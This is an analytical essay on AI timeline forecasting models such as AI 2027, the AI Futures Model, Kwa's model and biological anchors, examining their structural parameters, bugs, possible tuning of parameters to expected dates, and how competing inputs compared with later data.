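On the nanosecond test, the team argued that it is wrong to change only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on the level of capability, not the calendar date. Someone who believes the horizon doubles in 4.5 months at 15 minutes must also believe it doubled more slowly at every shorter horizon. The correct change is to shift the whole curve to the right, so that each horizon is reached later.

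The two readings give very different answers. On the team's reading, which slides the curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 196 months for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. That is absurd as history, though it is hard to say what a 15-nanosecond horizon would mean. For a more realistic change, such as a starting horizon of 5 minutes instead of 15, sliding the curve delays the date by eight months, while the original code delays it by just over one. A panel asked separately for a starting horizon and a doubling time would get the smaller effect, whether or not its members believed in it.

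Lifland says the chance of superexponential growth should also depend on the starting horizon, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. In a May 2025 revision, he replaced the fixed 45% chance with a schedule. Growth is superexponential from the start in 25% of simulations, and the chance that superexponential growth has begun rises as the horizon lengthens, eventually to about 90%. This change delayed the median by five months. The schedule begins at the current horizon, so anyone who enters a much lower starting horizon has to extend the schedule by hand.

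titotal thought the revised version was odder than the original. If growth is still exponential today, the recent speedup in METR's data can't be evidence for the superexponential phase. Only the argument that long tasks resemble each other remains, and it doesn't obviously predict constant doubling times followed by a sudden change.

The team conceded that its original case was underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Its main argument is based on the fact that METR measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length therefore has an infinite horizon. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

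Lifland tested this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. They could try each task about 100 times in the time allowed. If they can recognise a success, and each attempt has at least a 1.6% chance of succeeding, they will succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. titotal objected that people could accomplish an enormous amount given unlimited time, so an AI might never match them at every task length.

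Even if the team is right about the end point, its argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI overtakes people on the longest tasks. In that case, constant doubling times would give a better forecast for the next few years. Lifland considered such an abrupt change unlikely.

### A bug in the speedup

titotal also ran the model backwards. The code produced a research speedup from AI of about 0.6 for 2022, although a value of 1 means no help at all and Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant the speedup beyond 1 to grow exponentially. With a speedup of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at SC, it should reach 1.87 halfway through, but the code gave 3.06.

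Fixing this bug and the other problems critics found moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The May revision, which mostly followed suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, accounts for 18 of those 27 months, and fixing the bug accounts for the other nine. The revision's largest change, to how the model handles diminishing returns, added 13 months. The original model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. The revised one assumes that each doubling of the total research done so far brings the same amount of progress, so a constant speedup gradually loses its effect.

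Few of these changes reflect a new opinion about AI. Lifland kept his estimates of the current horizon, the doubling time and the requirement, and the forecast date still moved by more than two years. If an outside panel had supplied those inputs in April 2025, the forecast would have had the same errors.

### One forecaster in two models

When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025, it compared the old and new models using Lifland's inputs. With every parameter at its median, the time horizon extension model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder in the superexponential case, and the new model gave December 2031. The project then divided the five-year difference into four parts.

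| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year | Inputs |
| Less effect from AI research automation before SC | about 2 years | Structure |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year | Inputs |
| Computing power for experiments added as a limit on research | about 1 year | Structure |

By this count, the equations account for about three of the five years and the inputs for two. The parameter estimates also include 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier values implied. Other changes of opinion about the parameters account for only the remaining 0.4 years, approximately.

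The two years attributed to research automation reflect both the treatment of diminishing returns and lower speedups in the years before SC. About half of the reduction in those speedups came from fixing the bug, and the rest came from a new calculation that lowers the early speedups. The new calculation could count as an input, since it reflects a judgment about how useful partly capable AI will be. Moving its effect to the inputs column would bring inputs and structure closer to equal.

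The difference between the models also depends on which settings the old model starts with. With constant doubling times, the old model gave September 2028, which reduces the difference from five years to just over three. That one setting moves the old model's date by 20 months, more than any of the four changes except research automation. The size of each change's effect may also depend on the order in which the changes are made.

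This is still one of the few measurements of how much a forecast depends on the model's equations when the same person supplies the inputs. The AI Futures Project concluded that its improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The new model is also sensitive to its inputs, as the parameter changes the project made in spring 2026 show.

### Parameters that are structure in disguise

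Some of the numbers in these models do more than set a quantity. They determine what kind of equation the model uses.

The AI Futures Model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. If the next doubling of the time horizon takes τ orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the one after it takes dτ, the one after that d²τ, and so on. A value of 0.9 reproduces the 10% reduction in AI 2027, except that the unit is now effective compute and not time. If d is below 1, the total needed for an infinite horizon is

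τ / (1 − d)

With the parameter at 0.92, which Lifland chose as his median, the model reaches its end point after 12.5 times the compute growth needed for the next doubling. At 0.99, the multiple is 100. At 1, the growth is exponential and no amount of compute is enough, so a 1% change in the parameter, from 0.99 to 1, removes the finite end point.

According to METR, changing d can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate d well. An analyst who replaced the authors' inputs with a panel's but left d unchanged would omit a disagreement that can shift the forecast by up to 21 years.

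The growth factor also changes what the other parameters should be, so someone who disagrees with Kokotajlo about d can't simply borrow his other values. With those values fixed, setting d to 1 delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date came back to 2030. He wasn't sure that he should keep the rest fixed, because he would interpret time horizons differently if they grew exponentially, and might then choose a different horizon for the automated coder.

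A second example is how well computing power can substitute for researchers. Economists often describe this with a number ρ:

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is compute, weighted equally here. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, the square root of L × C, and unlimited compute gives unlimited output. When ρ is negative, a shortage of labour eventually limits output. The AI Futures Model uses a median of −0.15, at which unlimited compute could raise output by a factor of only about 100 in this formula.

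Kwa asked Lifland why the model didn't set ρ to zero, since zero is within the plausible range. As Kwa recalls, Lifland objected that infinite compute would then give infinite progress. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the period that matters. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies output by 2.9 when ρ is −0.15 and by 3.2 when it is zero. For a hundredfold increase, the figures are 6.8 and 10. The two forms give much closer results over the next decade than they do at infinite compute, so a panel could reasonably skip this question.

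The growth factor is different because it affects the forecast early. If a horizon starts at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it completes ten doublings 16 months sooner than it would with a constant doubling time. Testing over the range the forecast will cover can show which structural parameters matter and which make a difference only in extreme cases.

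### A model without time horizons

Kwa's own 8-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, removes the growth factor altogether. Alongside its equation for software progress, it has one for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E)))

C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply the share rises.

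To be conservative, Kwa left out superexponential growth and full automation, and assumed that faster work on one task can't make up for slow work on another. The Cobb-Douglas form for labour and compute, however, moves the forecast earlier.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research tasks that AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
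| Efficiency gain needed to go from half the tasks to 73% | 4.5 to 67 times |
| Sum of the exponents on labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| Rate at which software improvements get harder (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Research staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in METR's summary and mid-2032 further down the page. A rough calculation shows why the median can't be far from there. Going from 25% or 50% of tasks to 99% takes between 3.0 and 10.4 OOMs of effective compute, depending on the values taken from the ranges in the second and third rows. In January 2026, software and compute together were growing 13-fold a year, or 1.1 OOMs. At that constant pace, AI would reach 99% between late 2028 and early 2035.

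Research in the simulation can move faster or slower than this pace, because automation speeds it up while rising difficulty and slower compute growth hold it back. But Kwa gave the uncertain inputs triangular distributions, which assign no probability to values outside their ranges. No simulated future can include a 100-fold efficiency gain for the step to 73%, for example. So although this model has no built-in ceiling like the one at 10D, the hard limits on its inputs keep most of its dates within a narrow period.

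The structure of Kwa's model also affects the milestone. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs of effective compute, and the curve never reaches 100%. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding does reach 100%, because its ceiling is 105%. If the two curves had the same midpoint and slope, the AI Futures Model would need about a third fewer OOMs beyond the midpoint to reach full automation than Kwa's would need to reach 99%. Neither ceiling comes from data, and few people on a panel would realise that they disagreed about where the ceiling should be.

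Kwa's result is good evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential time horizons. His parameter values came partly from other timeline models, so the result isn't an independent elicitation. He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but considered this infeasible because there had been so little automation to measure.

### Asking a panel about the equations

The AI Futures Project added its uplift and revenue methods in mid-2026, partly because of disagreement about superexponential growth, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The agreement of these two methods with the time horizon method tests one part of the model's structure. But all three use the same equations for research progress and the same projections of compute and staff, so an error in any of these would move all three dates together.

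An outside panel can supply the growth factor if the question is about tasks and not about d. A survey could include the question, "Suppose AI research continues at today's pace, with no extra help from AI. How long will it take to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, compared with going from one hour to two?" The two steps are about 7.3 doublings apart, so an answer of "half as long" implies a growth factor of 0.5^(1/7.3), or 0.91, while "the same" implies exponential growth.

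A second comparison shows whether the equation fits that person's beliefs. With a growth factor of 0.91, going from one year to two should take about 71% as long as going from one month to two. If the person answers 20%, they expect the speedup to come late, and no single value of d can represent that.

Lifland tried something similar on himself, estimating how hard the doublings would be at different horizons without looking at what his answers implied for the equation. They implied that the equation made doublings shorten too quickly at low horizons relative to high ones. He tried other functions, found none that was both better and comparably simple, and kept the original. Even the model's builder held beliefs that couldn't be expressed with its parameters, so a panel of outsiders will probably include several people with the same problem.

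The panel's answers should be run through more than one model. An organiser could run each person's inputs through the AI Futures Model twice, once with that person's growth factor and once with d set to 1, and then through Kwa's equations, which need no time horizon. Both models use today's speedup from AI and the growth of compute and research staff, so the panel would have to answer only a few extra questions. The results could go in a table with a row for each person and a column for each run. Anyone whose date changed a lot between columns would know that it depended on an assumption about the shape of progress.

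## Whether authors choose parameters to fit a date they expect

Lifland estimated the difficulty of each doubling without looking at what his answers implied. Authors can usually look, and critics suspect that many published forecasts come from adjusting parameters until the date seems right. If the critics are correct, a model's median is just the date its author already expected, and it gives readers no reason to change their minds.

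Small adjustments to the parameters would be enough to produce an expected date. Suppose a model has ten judged parameters, and a 6% change in any of them changes the wait by 6%. An author who adjusts all ten by 6% toward an earlier date shortens an eight-year wait to 4.3 years. Most judged parameters are uncertain by far more than 6%, so a reviewer who checked the values one by one would find nothing wrong, and the author might not notice the bias either.

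### A median of 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet

Two forecasters argued about this around the end of 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked when she built her model, reached its long timelines by invalid reasoning and let them control its funding. He invited insiders to prove him wrong.

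In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to a value he thought more correct, and getting a median of about 2030. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo didn't think he had done this. He believed that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say exactly what had caused what. He agreed that people generally tend to fit models to their intuitions, and even embraced this, because a model helps him express and refine a view, and sometimes changes it.

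The objection is weaker than it seems, because a model should give different dates when people supply different inputs, and two people can disagree about the compute requirement without either having a date in mind. Relying on intuition about compute therefore doesn't show that someone chose the parameter to fit an expected date. Kokotajlo had also been telling people that Cotra's compute requirement was much too high, so he had a reason for at least one of his changes that didn't depend on a date.

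The timing of his revisions fits his account but can't confirm it. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its authors' forecasts, his median was around 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November. Cotra's September draft and GPT-3 both came out between those dates, and the history doesn't include a reason for the change. The November figure is also for a different event, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

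Kokotajlo once praised Cotra's framework for requiring few assumptions. Someone who thinks a lack of data will slow AI progress can still use it by raising the compute requirement. But because the framework can fit almost any opinion about timelines, its results will rarely conflict with what the user already believes. It can show people what their beliefs about compute imply, and the result may surprise them, but they can always change an input until it matches what they expected.

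### Pressure from other people's opinions

An author might also choose parameters to fit a date that other people expect. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on Cotra's biological anchors model blamed its late date mainly on one input, algorithmic progress. A commenter suggested that if Cotra had got that input right, other parameters might have shifted to preserve a date that sounded reasonable to the people around her. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion in the field, and that she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events.

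Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust, because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, and rounding its result up instead of down would still have given a date that was much too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other inputs.

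The commenter is right that Cotra had room to adjust the parameters, since the anchors alone range over 13 orders of magnitude. But that isn't evidence that Cotra adjusted them to reach a particular date, and the commenter acknowledged that the theory is hard to falsify.

According to one reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, models by Open Philanthropy's researchers disagreed about the date. Biological anchors gave a median about 30 years away, the statistical model "semi-informative priors" gave a much later one, and Davidson's takeoff model gave a much earlier one. This is partial evidence that the foundation's opinion didn't fix the date, because the models should have agreed if it had. Someone who helped build Davidson's model added that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT made short timelines more respectable.

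These replies are evidence against a single official date, but they don't rule out milder pressure. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. If such views stayed private, the published models are a poor record of what people believed when they chose their inputs.

### A check on the belief or its source

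The date in AI 2027 came before the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The writing began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. The earliest reference to results from the timelines model is from December 2024.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their scenario a best guess informed by trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. They wrote it one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded that version and wrote another the same way. The timelines model was one of several supplements.

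After titotal's critique, a reader complained that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to the authors' intuitions. A defender who was not an author replied that the reader had misunderstood the supplement's purpose. The defender said the authors already had general arguments that AI might soon matter a great deal, and used the timelines model as a sanity check that their view didn't obviously contradict reasonable assumptions about existing trends. The reader wasn't satisfied, because titotal's six curves had shown how easily someone free to choose the function can make a date consistent with a trend.

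Defending the model as a sanity check weakens it as evidence for the date. A sanity check is informative only if it could have failed, and passing it shows that 2027 was possible, not that it was likely. Someone who already knew that the authors expected AGI in about 2027 would learn little more about the date from a model used this way.

Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but thought he had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He considered adding a prominent warning about this, but worried that some readers would then dismiss the model completely. He also said that the modelling had changed both his forecast and Kokotajlo's. Their published medians can help test this claim.

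### What the published medians show

If authors choose parameters to fit a date they expect, the model's output should be close to that date, and their own forecasts shouldn't change after they run it. If they learn from the model, its output should sometimes surprise them, and their forecasts should then move toward it. A close match doesn't prove that an author fitted the parameters, because an author with accurate intuitions would also get one.

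The table gives Lifland's medians for AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Median | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's view |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did better than he expected on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Doesn't remember exactly, but probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Doesn't remember, but partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
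| December 2024 | 2032 | Early AI 2027 model results, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the two AI 2027 models |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

Lifland's median moved 25 years earlier, to 2035, before he had any model results of his own to cite. He attributes the next four revisions at least partly to models, and they moved the median four years earlier and then back to 2035.

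Those four revisions are hard to explain if he was choosing parameters to match his own date. In April 2025, the two AI 2027 models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while he forecast 2030 and published the disagreement. The AI Futures Model then gave a later date than he had expected. In January 2026, his final AGI median was January 2035, up from 2033 six months earlier. That was still a year and a half earlier than the model's median, which was therefore about mid-2036.

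The AI 2027 models could still have been fitted to the scenario's date instead of Lifland's. The models' medians were close to Kokotajlo's 2027, and Lifland knew which year the scenario was about. Lifland's own medians don't rule this out, since they show only that the models' medians differed from his.

Kokotajlo's history contains less evidence either way.

| When | Median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
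| 2018 | 2070 | None; inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None; inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Mainly the benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | None, but he had just discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt |
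| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress was slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |

He attributes only one revision to a model, the one in February 2025, which changed his median by one year. In the same statement, he said the argument had probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI, had already shaped his intuitions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with his inputs gave a median of late 2029 for the automated coder (AC), the same as his final forecast. They could match because he fitted the model to his date or because he trusted the model enough to adopt its answer.

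Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland mostly cited models as the reason, while Kokotajlo mostly cited events. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Neither explanation accounts for why their dates moved together. The two work together and follow the same news, so either may have attributed to a model a change that would have happened anyway.

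Kokotajlo and Lifland also continued to disagree. The gap between their AGI medians was about three years in April 2025 and four in January 2026. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published final AC medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. A reader pointed out that the two weren't converging, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Part of the gap comes from adjustments each author makes outside the model. Still, if their beliefs had come mainly from the model, sharing it for this long should have brought them closer.

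### Why authors' recollections are weak evidence

The AI Futures Project assembled these histories in January 2026, when some of the reasons in them were already years old. Lifland says he has forgotten why he made two of his revisions. Kokotajlo's earliest medians are guesses based on a single probability, and his later ones refer to several different milestones. The history gives both early 2022 and late 2022 as the date he joined OpenAI.

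Better records would solve only part of the problem. Authors know that they changed their minds after seeing a model's result, but they can't observe what they would have believed without it. They may also look harder for mistakes when a date surprises them, so the errors that survive will tend to push the output toward the date they expected. The speedup bug in AI 2027 moved Lifland's forecast nine months earlier, in the direction of the scenario, and went unnoticed until an outsider ran the code backwards.

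People can also misreport their current views. A forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, closer to Kokotajlo on coding and to Lifland on superintelligence. He then checked his numbers and wrote that he was close to Lifland on both AC and AGI, and that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

The direction of the revisions suggests that authors may instead be slow to accept evidence from any source. Forecasters who had already taken all the evidence into account couldn't predict which way they would move next. Lifland's first five revisions all made his date earlier. If each direction had been equally likely, the chance of all five going the same way would be 1 in 16. That is only a hint, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly thinks that many of the forecasters who shortened their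 timelines in November 2026 were correcting an earlier failure to update and should have moved months before.

### Three methods with one forecaster's inputs

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project seemed to have much better evidence that its dates didn't come from its authors' expectations. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three ways of setting the AC requirement (coding uplift, AI company revenue and time horizon) gave nearly the same date. He wrote that he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he saw the match as some reason for more confidence.

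The methods do use different data. The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating a company's revenue to its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reached AC. The time horizon method extends a different trend to a different end point, which the forecaster also guesses. In the uplift method, the forecaster instead supplies today's uplift and its current growth rate, and the model calculates the capability at which AC arrives.

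The same person made all the guesses. Someone who feels that AC is close will tend to choose a modest revenue, a short time horizon and fast growth in uplift, and the three dates will agree because one feeling influenced all of them. This can happen even with the revenue method, which has the most public data. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected a slowdown and chose medians of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If AC required 30 times today's revenue, reaching it would take about five months longer at sixfold annual growth than at tenfold.

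The three methods also share the rest of the model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, they would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent methods, by the formula for panels with correlated errors. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it can't be close to zero.

Kokotajlo added a fourth comparison based on how fast events were following the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, AC arrives 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this becomes 28 months, or mid-2027. He noted that this result converged with the other three methods and moved his forecast a month earlier. The 75% comes from observation, but the 21 months come from a scenario whose timeline matched his own median when he started writing it. His old prior on the date therefore entered the calculation again, so the result's agreement with his new estimates is not fully independent evidence for them.

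The authors tried to guard against unconscious bias by not looking at results while choosing parameters. The AI Futures Project discloses one exception, in which Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Not looking is also a weaker safeguard when a formula has only three inputs, because the authors had worked with such models for more than a year and would have known roughly what date a five-month doubling time implies.

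In a better test, three forecasters who hadn't compared notes would each supply the inputs for one method. Agreement between their dates would be much stronger evidence. The August forecasts suggest the dates might not agree, since the three authors' final medians spanned more than two years.

Three months later, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress fell outside almost all of Kokotajlo's distribution. In August, he had given a 50% chance that an AI could replace even the best human research team before 2029. By November, all the authors expected this in 2027 and named METR's report as the largest single reason. They couldn't have anticipated this change from the agreement between the three methods, because all three used the same equations for the effect of automation on research.

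The new forecasts also show that a model can shape its authors' views, or at least match them, on questions the data do little to answer. The authors gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but expect progress in other fields to wait for data that are slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on how automating AI research would affect progress in other fields, so the AGI forecasts moved because the authors treat AGI as one more milestone of AI research, as it is in their model.

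### Hiding the date during the analysis

Physicists have the same problem when they measure a quantity with a well-known expected value, and many use blind analysis, making every decision about the data before they can see the result.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, measures how fast the spin of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, rotates in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value that seemed to conflict with theory, so the analysts knew which results would be exciting. Two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the true one secret in an envelope. The analysts could still compare methods and look for errors, but every result they saw was shifted by an unknown amount. In February 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished, they opened the envelope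 and put in the real frequency, which gave a result close to Brookhaven's.

A timeline model could use a secret factor to hide the forecast date from its author. A colleague picks a number between 0.5 and 2, and the program multiplies every waiting time by it before showing the result. If the number is 1.6, a wait of 8 years appears as 12.8. The author can still see that fixing a bug shortened the wait by a quarter, or that the simulation's results have stabilized, but can't tell whether the date is near the expected one. The program would also have to hide any chart with calendar years. The colleague reveals the factor once the parameters and code are final, and the author publishes that first result even if later corrections change it.

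Blinding would work less well for timeline models than it does in physics. A hidden factor stops an author from aiming at a specific date such as 2030, but the author still knows that faster growth means an earlier date and can choose every input to make the date earlier. An author who has used the model before also remembers how it responds to changes in its inputs. Blinding is therefore most useful for choices whose effect on the date is hard to guess, such as how to treat diminishing returns or when to stop looking for bugs. Inputs that obviously move the date in one direction need estimates from outsiders.

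Forecasters can also use a fixed rule to account for new evidence instead of adjusting parameters by hand. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues left the model's parameter distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, a figure they inferred from METR's report. The median date for an AI that could replace the best research team became February 2027. When they also required a pace of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining futures than in most of those that met the first condition. This method shows readers how each observation changed the forecast. Lifland and colleagues still chose which observations to use, so they would have to fix the list before running the filter to rule out choosing observations for their effect on the date.

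Authors could make their date priors checkable too. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's post wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that doesn't reveal the text but lets readers check later that it hasn't changed. An author could publish the hash of a date prior before building a model, then release the date along with the model's first result. Readers would then see how far apart the two were without relying on anyone's memory.

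## How the competing inputs compared with later data

A rerun can show that a panel and a model's authors chose different inputs, but judging whose were better requires later data. Many inputs can be checked long before the milestone, which may be decades away. In the invented example, the authors expected effective compute to grow by 1.0 OOM a year and the panel expected 0.4. After two years, effective compute would have grown 100-fold at the authors' rate and about sixfold at the panel's. Measuring it then would show which rate was closer, although the two forecast dates would still be 6 and 18 years away.

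The superforecasters' inputs from the 2022 tournament moved the median in Cotra's biological anchors model from 2050 to about 2090. Cotra's starting values and the superforecasters' were both for 2024 or 2025, so they can be checked against later data. The table compares them with later estimates from Epoch AI, several of which come from its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026.

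| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | about $390 million (2024), $490 million (2025) | Cotra |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.6 years | Cotra |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^18 or 1.0 × 10^18 | Depends on the measure |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | Cotra |
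| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | Superforecasters |

The three rates are long-run averages, in Cotra's case up to 2100, so a few years of data can't determine them. But all three trends have so far been faster than either side expected. Averaging the two sets of inputs would therefore not have helped.

### The largest training run

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, eleven times the superforecasters' median for the year's largest run. Even the lowest values give $130 million, almost twice their 95th percentile of $70 million.

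Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about double Epoch AI's estimate of what it cost to train xAI's Grok 4, $490 million. Epoch's estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, and Cotra's error would be smaller if there was a larger unreleased run. Hadshar's compromise of $650 million came closer than either forecast.

The superforecasters' figure was already too low in 2023, when Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, was about $50 million. Hadshar called it striking that the tournament forecast had failed so soon, since it came after Cotra's and was for an earlier date. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and before anyone had serious information about GPT-4, though Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing power, and GPT-3 had since shown what larger training runs could do.

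Their forecasts for 2030 were no better. The median was $100 million and the 95th percentile $250 million, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than either. The tournament's experts started with higher forecasts for 2030 but lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate.

The teams had seen the relevant arguments on both sides but gave too much weight to the cautious ones. Hadshar lists some of their reasons for expecting low spending: companies were cutting costs, a shortage of text would keep language models small, and recent spending may have been about status. Other forecasters pointed to competition between rich companies and expected investment to grow as AI became more valuable.

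These errors in the starting value have little effect on a forecast date. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, so Cotra's $1 billion was about seven months early and the superforecasters' $35 million was about two years late. The growth rates matter far more. Spending rises 32% a year at Cotra's rate and 9% a year at the superforecasters' rate.

### Compute per dollar

Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best available chip was 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, well above the top of the superforecasters' range, 1.5 × 10^18. Hadshar concluded that Cotra's 2022 figure of 3.8 × 10^18 would necessarily be more accurate.

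The result is different for an actual training run. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing by its cost of $490 million gives 1.0 × 10^18 operations per dollar, which is inside the superforecasters' range and 1.5 times their median. Cotra's 2022 figure was almost four times too high, and her original 2020 figure, 4 × 10^17, was too low by a factor of 2.5.

Both comparisons are valid. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, and the superforecasters got that wrong. But biological anchors uses the answer to calculate how much training a developer can afford, and their number was better than Cotra's for that purpose. A forecaster can miss a question and still supply a good input, because the question only approximates the quantity the model requires.

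Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is closer to Cotra's rate of 32% than to the superforecasters' 18%. Three years is a short period for measuring this trend, because performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the hardest input to score. Researchers have to infer it from how much compute different systems needed to reach the same performance, and the answer depends on the task. Epoch AI estimates that language model algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Cotra's halving times imply gains of 22% to 41% a year and the superforecasters' median implies 54%, so the superforecasters were closer to Epoch's estimate but still far below it.

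The superforecasters had answered a question about image classifiers. An Epoch AI estimate from December 2022, based on historical data, put the halving time for these at 0.75 years, which is also less than half the superforecasters' median.

The same data can be used to check the inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. A threefold yearly gain is 0.48 orders of magnitude, within Epoch AI's range of 0.21 to 0.65 and above the superforecasters' range of 0.09 to 0.20. Epoch AI's range for spending growth, 34% to 91% a year, was too low, but the superforecasters' range of 6.4% to 11% was much further off. Epoch AI supplied both the model's inputs and the later estimates, so it is not a neutral judge, but the spending gap is too wide for that to matter much.

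The panel was more independent of Cotra than any of the individuals who reran her model, but it was also much less accurate on spending. Independence removes one source of error, the influence of the authors' expectations, but it doesn't give the panel better information about AI companies. People who know a field well enough to forecast its spending have probably also seen its famous forecasts, so recruiting only people who haven't seen them may reduce accuracy.

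### Why biological anchors came out late

In a 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks why a model with mostly sound assumptions gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He compares the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, using a 2025 recalculation by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas the newer figure is 10.7-fold.

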